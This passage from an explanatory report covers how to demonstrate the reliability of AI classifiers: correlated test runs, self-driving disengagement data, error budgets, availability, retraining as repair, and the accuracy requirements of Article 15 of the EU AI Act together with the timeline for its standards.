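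Assuming independence between runs doesn't always make a reliability claim too optimistic. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the effect depends on the software's true reliability, the order of successes and failures, and the kind of dependence between runs. An assessor seldom knows the true reliability or the kind of dependence, so some doubt about independence should remain even after a test with no failures.

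Pan and colleagues show the effect in real data. They analysed disengagements, in which a self-driving car under test leaves autonomous mode, on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The last column compares the variance of the monthly counts with the variance they would have if disengagements were independent.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Variance ratio |
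|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, so disengagement counts are hard to compare without the miles driven. Waymo's apparent improvement is no longer clear once the analysis allows for extra variance. Its estimated trend is almost two standard errors below zero if the events are independent, but only 1.3 after the correction. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's figures justify more monitoring but not an announcement of progress. The correction widens the intervals but doesn't identify the cause of the extra variance, which could be bursts of related faults or changes in routes and vehicles. An operator that counts missed attacks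 by month can run the same check, using the number of attacks in place of miles.

### Performance floors, error budgets and availability

Operators of online services usually state reliability as a target for a period, and the same terms work for a classifier.

A performance floor is the lowest acceptable performance in each measurement window, such as 90% recall over any week. An error budget is the number of errors a target allows. A target of 99% correct on a million decisions a month allows 10,000 errors. If a detector normally makes 6,000 a month, it has 4,000 left for incidents. An incident that raises its error rate to 15% would use those up in about 20 hours.

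When attacks are rare, a single budget for all errors has the same flaw as accuracy, because a detector can meet it without catching any attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million flows contain 1,000 attacks. A detector that never raises an alarm makes 1,000 errors, well within a budget of 10,000. The example detector misses 50 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms, so it exceeds the budget by 40. The operator should therefore set separate budgets, such as 60 missed attacks and 12,000 false alarms.

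Availability is the share of time for which the service meets its floor:

availability = time above the floor / (time above the floor + time to repair).

If a detector typically stays above its floor for 50 days and then needs 2 days of repair, its availability is 50/52, or 96.2%. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time above the floor would raise availability to 98.0%, so the operator can choose the cheaper option.

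The time to repair has to start when performance falls, not when somebody notices. If analysts need 30 days to label the inputs that reveal the problem and the repair takes two more, the detector spends 32 days below the floor in each cycle, and its availability is 61%. An operator that counted only the two days of repair would still report 96.2%. Availability also doesn't measure how far performance fell, which the loss area and the other recovery measures are meant to capture.

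This use of "availability" is broader than the usual one, in which a system is available if it is running. Rabanser and colleagues leave availability and repair time out of their reliability scores for agents, arguing that both depend on the infrastructure running the model, not on the agent's behavior. That is reasonable for server outages. But a classifier can also fall below its floor while every server is working, and repairing it then means changing the classifier itself.

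### Retraining as repair

Pan and colleagues argue that engineers can keep most of their established methods for AI systems if they reinterpret some of the terms.

| Term | For a machine | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Stress in an accelerated test | Heat, vibration or heavy use | Altered inputs, unusual class mixes, malicious content |
| Exposure | Hours of running or miles | Miles, hours spent on tasks, or calls to software tools |
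| Repair | Replacing a part | Retraining, changing a policy or tightening a control |
| Reliability growth | Fewer failures as engineers remove faults | Fewer failures after successive retrainings or policy changes |

Unlike replacing a worn part, which usually returns a machine to a known state, retraining produces an untested classifier that can fail on inputs the old one handled correctly. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, its data sources or its tools change. Engineers should record each change, retest the parts it affects, and compare the failure rates before and after.

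Frequent retraining keeps a classifier current but makes its reliability harder to prove, because each new version needs its own trials. An operator that can label 2,000 inputs a month needs 15 months to collect 30,000 trials. If it retrains every month, no version gets more than 2,000 trials, and even a version that never fails can only be shown to have a failure rate below 1 in 667.

Some of the evidence for an old version can carry over to a new one, because on the same inputs the new version's error rate can exceed the old one's by no more than their churn. Suppose the operator has shown that the old version's error rate is below 0.01%, and the two versions disagree on 0.05% of the flows. The new version's error rate on that traffic is then below 0.06%. Counting the disagreements doesn't require labels. This argument fails if the traffic or the true classes have changed, which is often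 the reason for retraining. The operator could instead make the claim about the classifier together with a fixed retraining rule, and count failures across versions.

Pan and colleagues offer a perspective on existing methods. Their case studies illustrate those methods but do not test the full programme on a deployed classifier. They see a lack of suitable data as the main obstacle. Public reports of AI incidents describe failures but seldom record how much the system was used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They call for field records that link each failure to the amount of use, the software version and the repair that followed.

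### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems that reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The systems should also be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and protected against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

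The article requires an appropriate level of performance as well as consistency, which rules out detector C, whose performance is perfectly steady but useless. But it sets no number for either. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Of the four parts of a reliability claim, the article supplies the period (the whole lifecycle) and some of the evidence (declared accuracy). The provider still has to define failure and describe the conditions of use precisely enough to test them. The phrase "throughout their lifecycle" also suggests that accuracy declared for one version is not enough after retraining.

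These duties do not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the supporting standards were late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a harmonised standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

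As of October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. The Commission's request treats accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to help write them. Work on accuracy is at an early stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of Part 4, "Accuracy". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that part as covering terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors. Another DIN record still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency, so the committee has probably rearranged the parts.

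In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the accuracy and robustness standards are published, a provider can't rely on them for a presumption of conformity, so it has to choose its own measures of consistent performance and be ready to justify them to a regulator.
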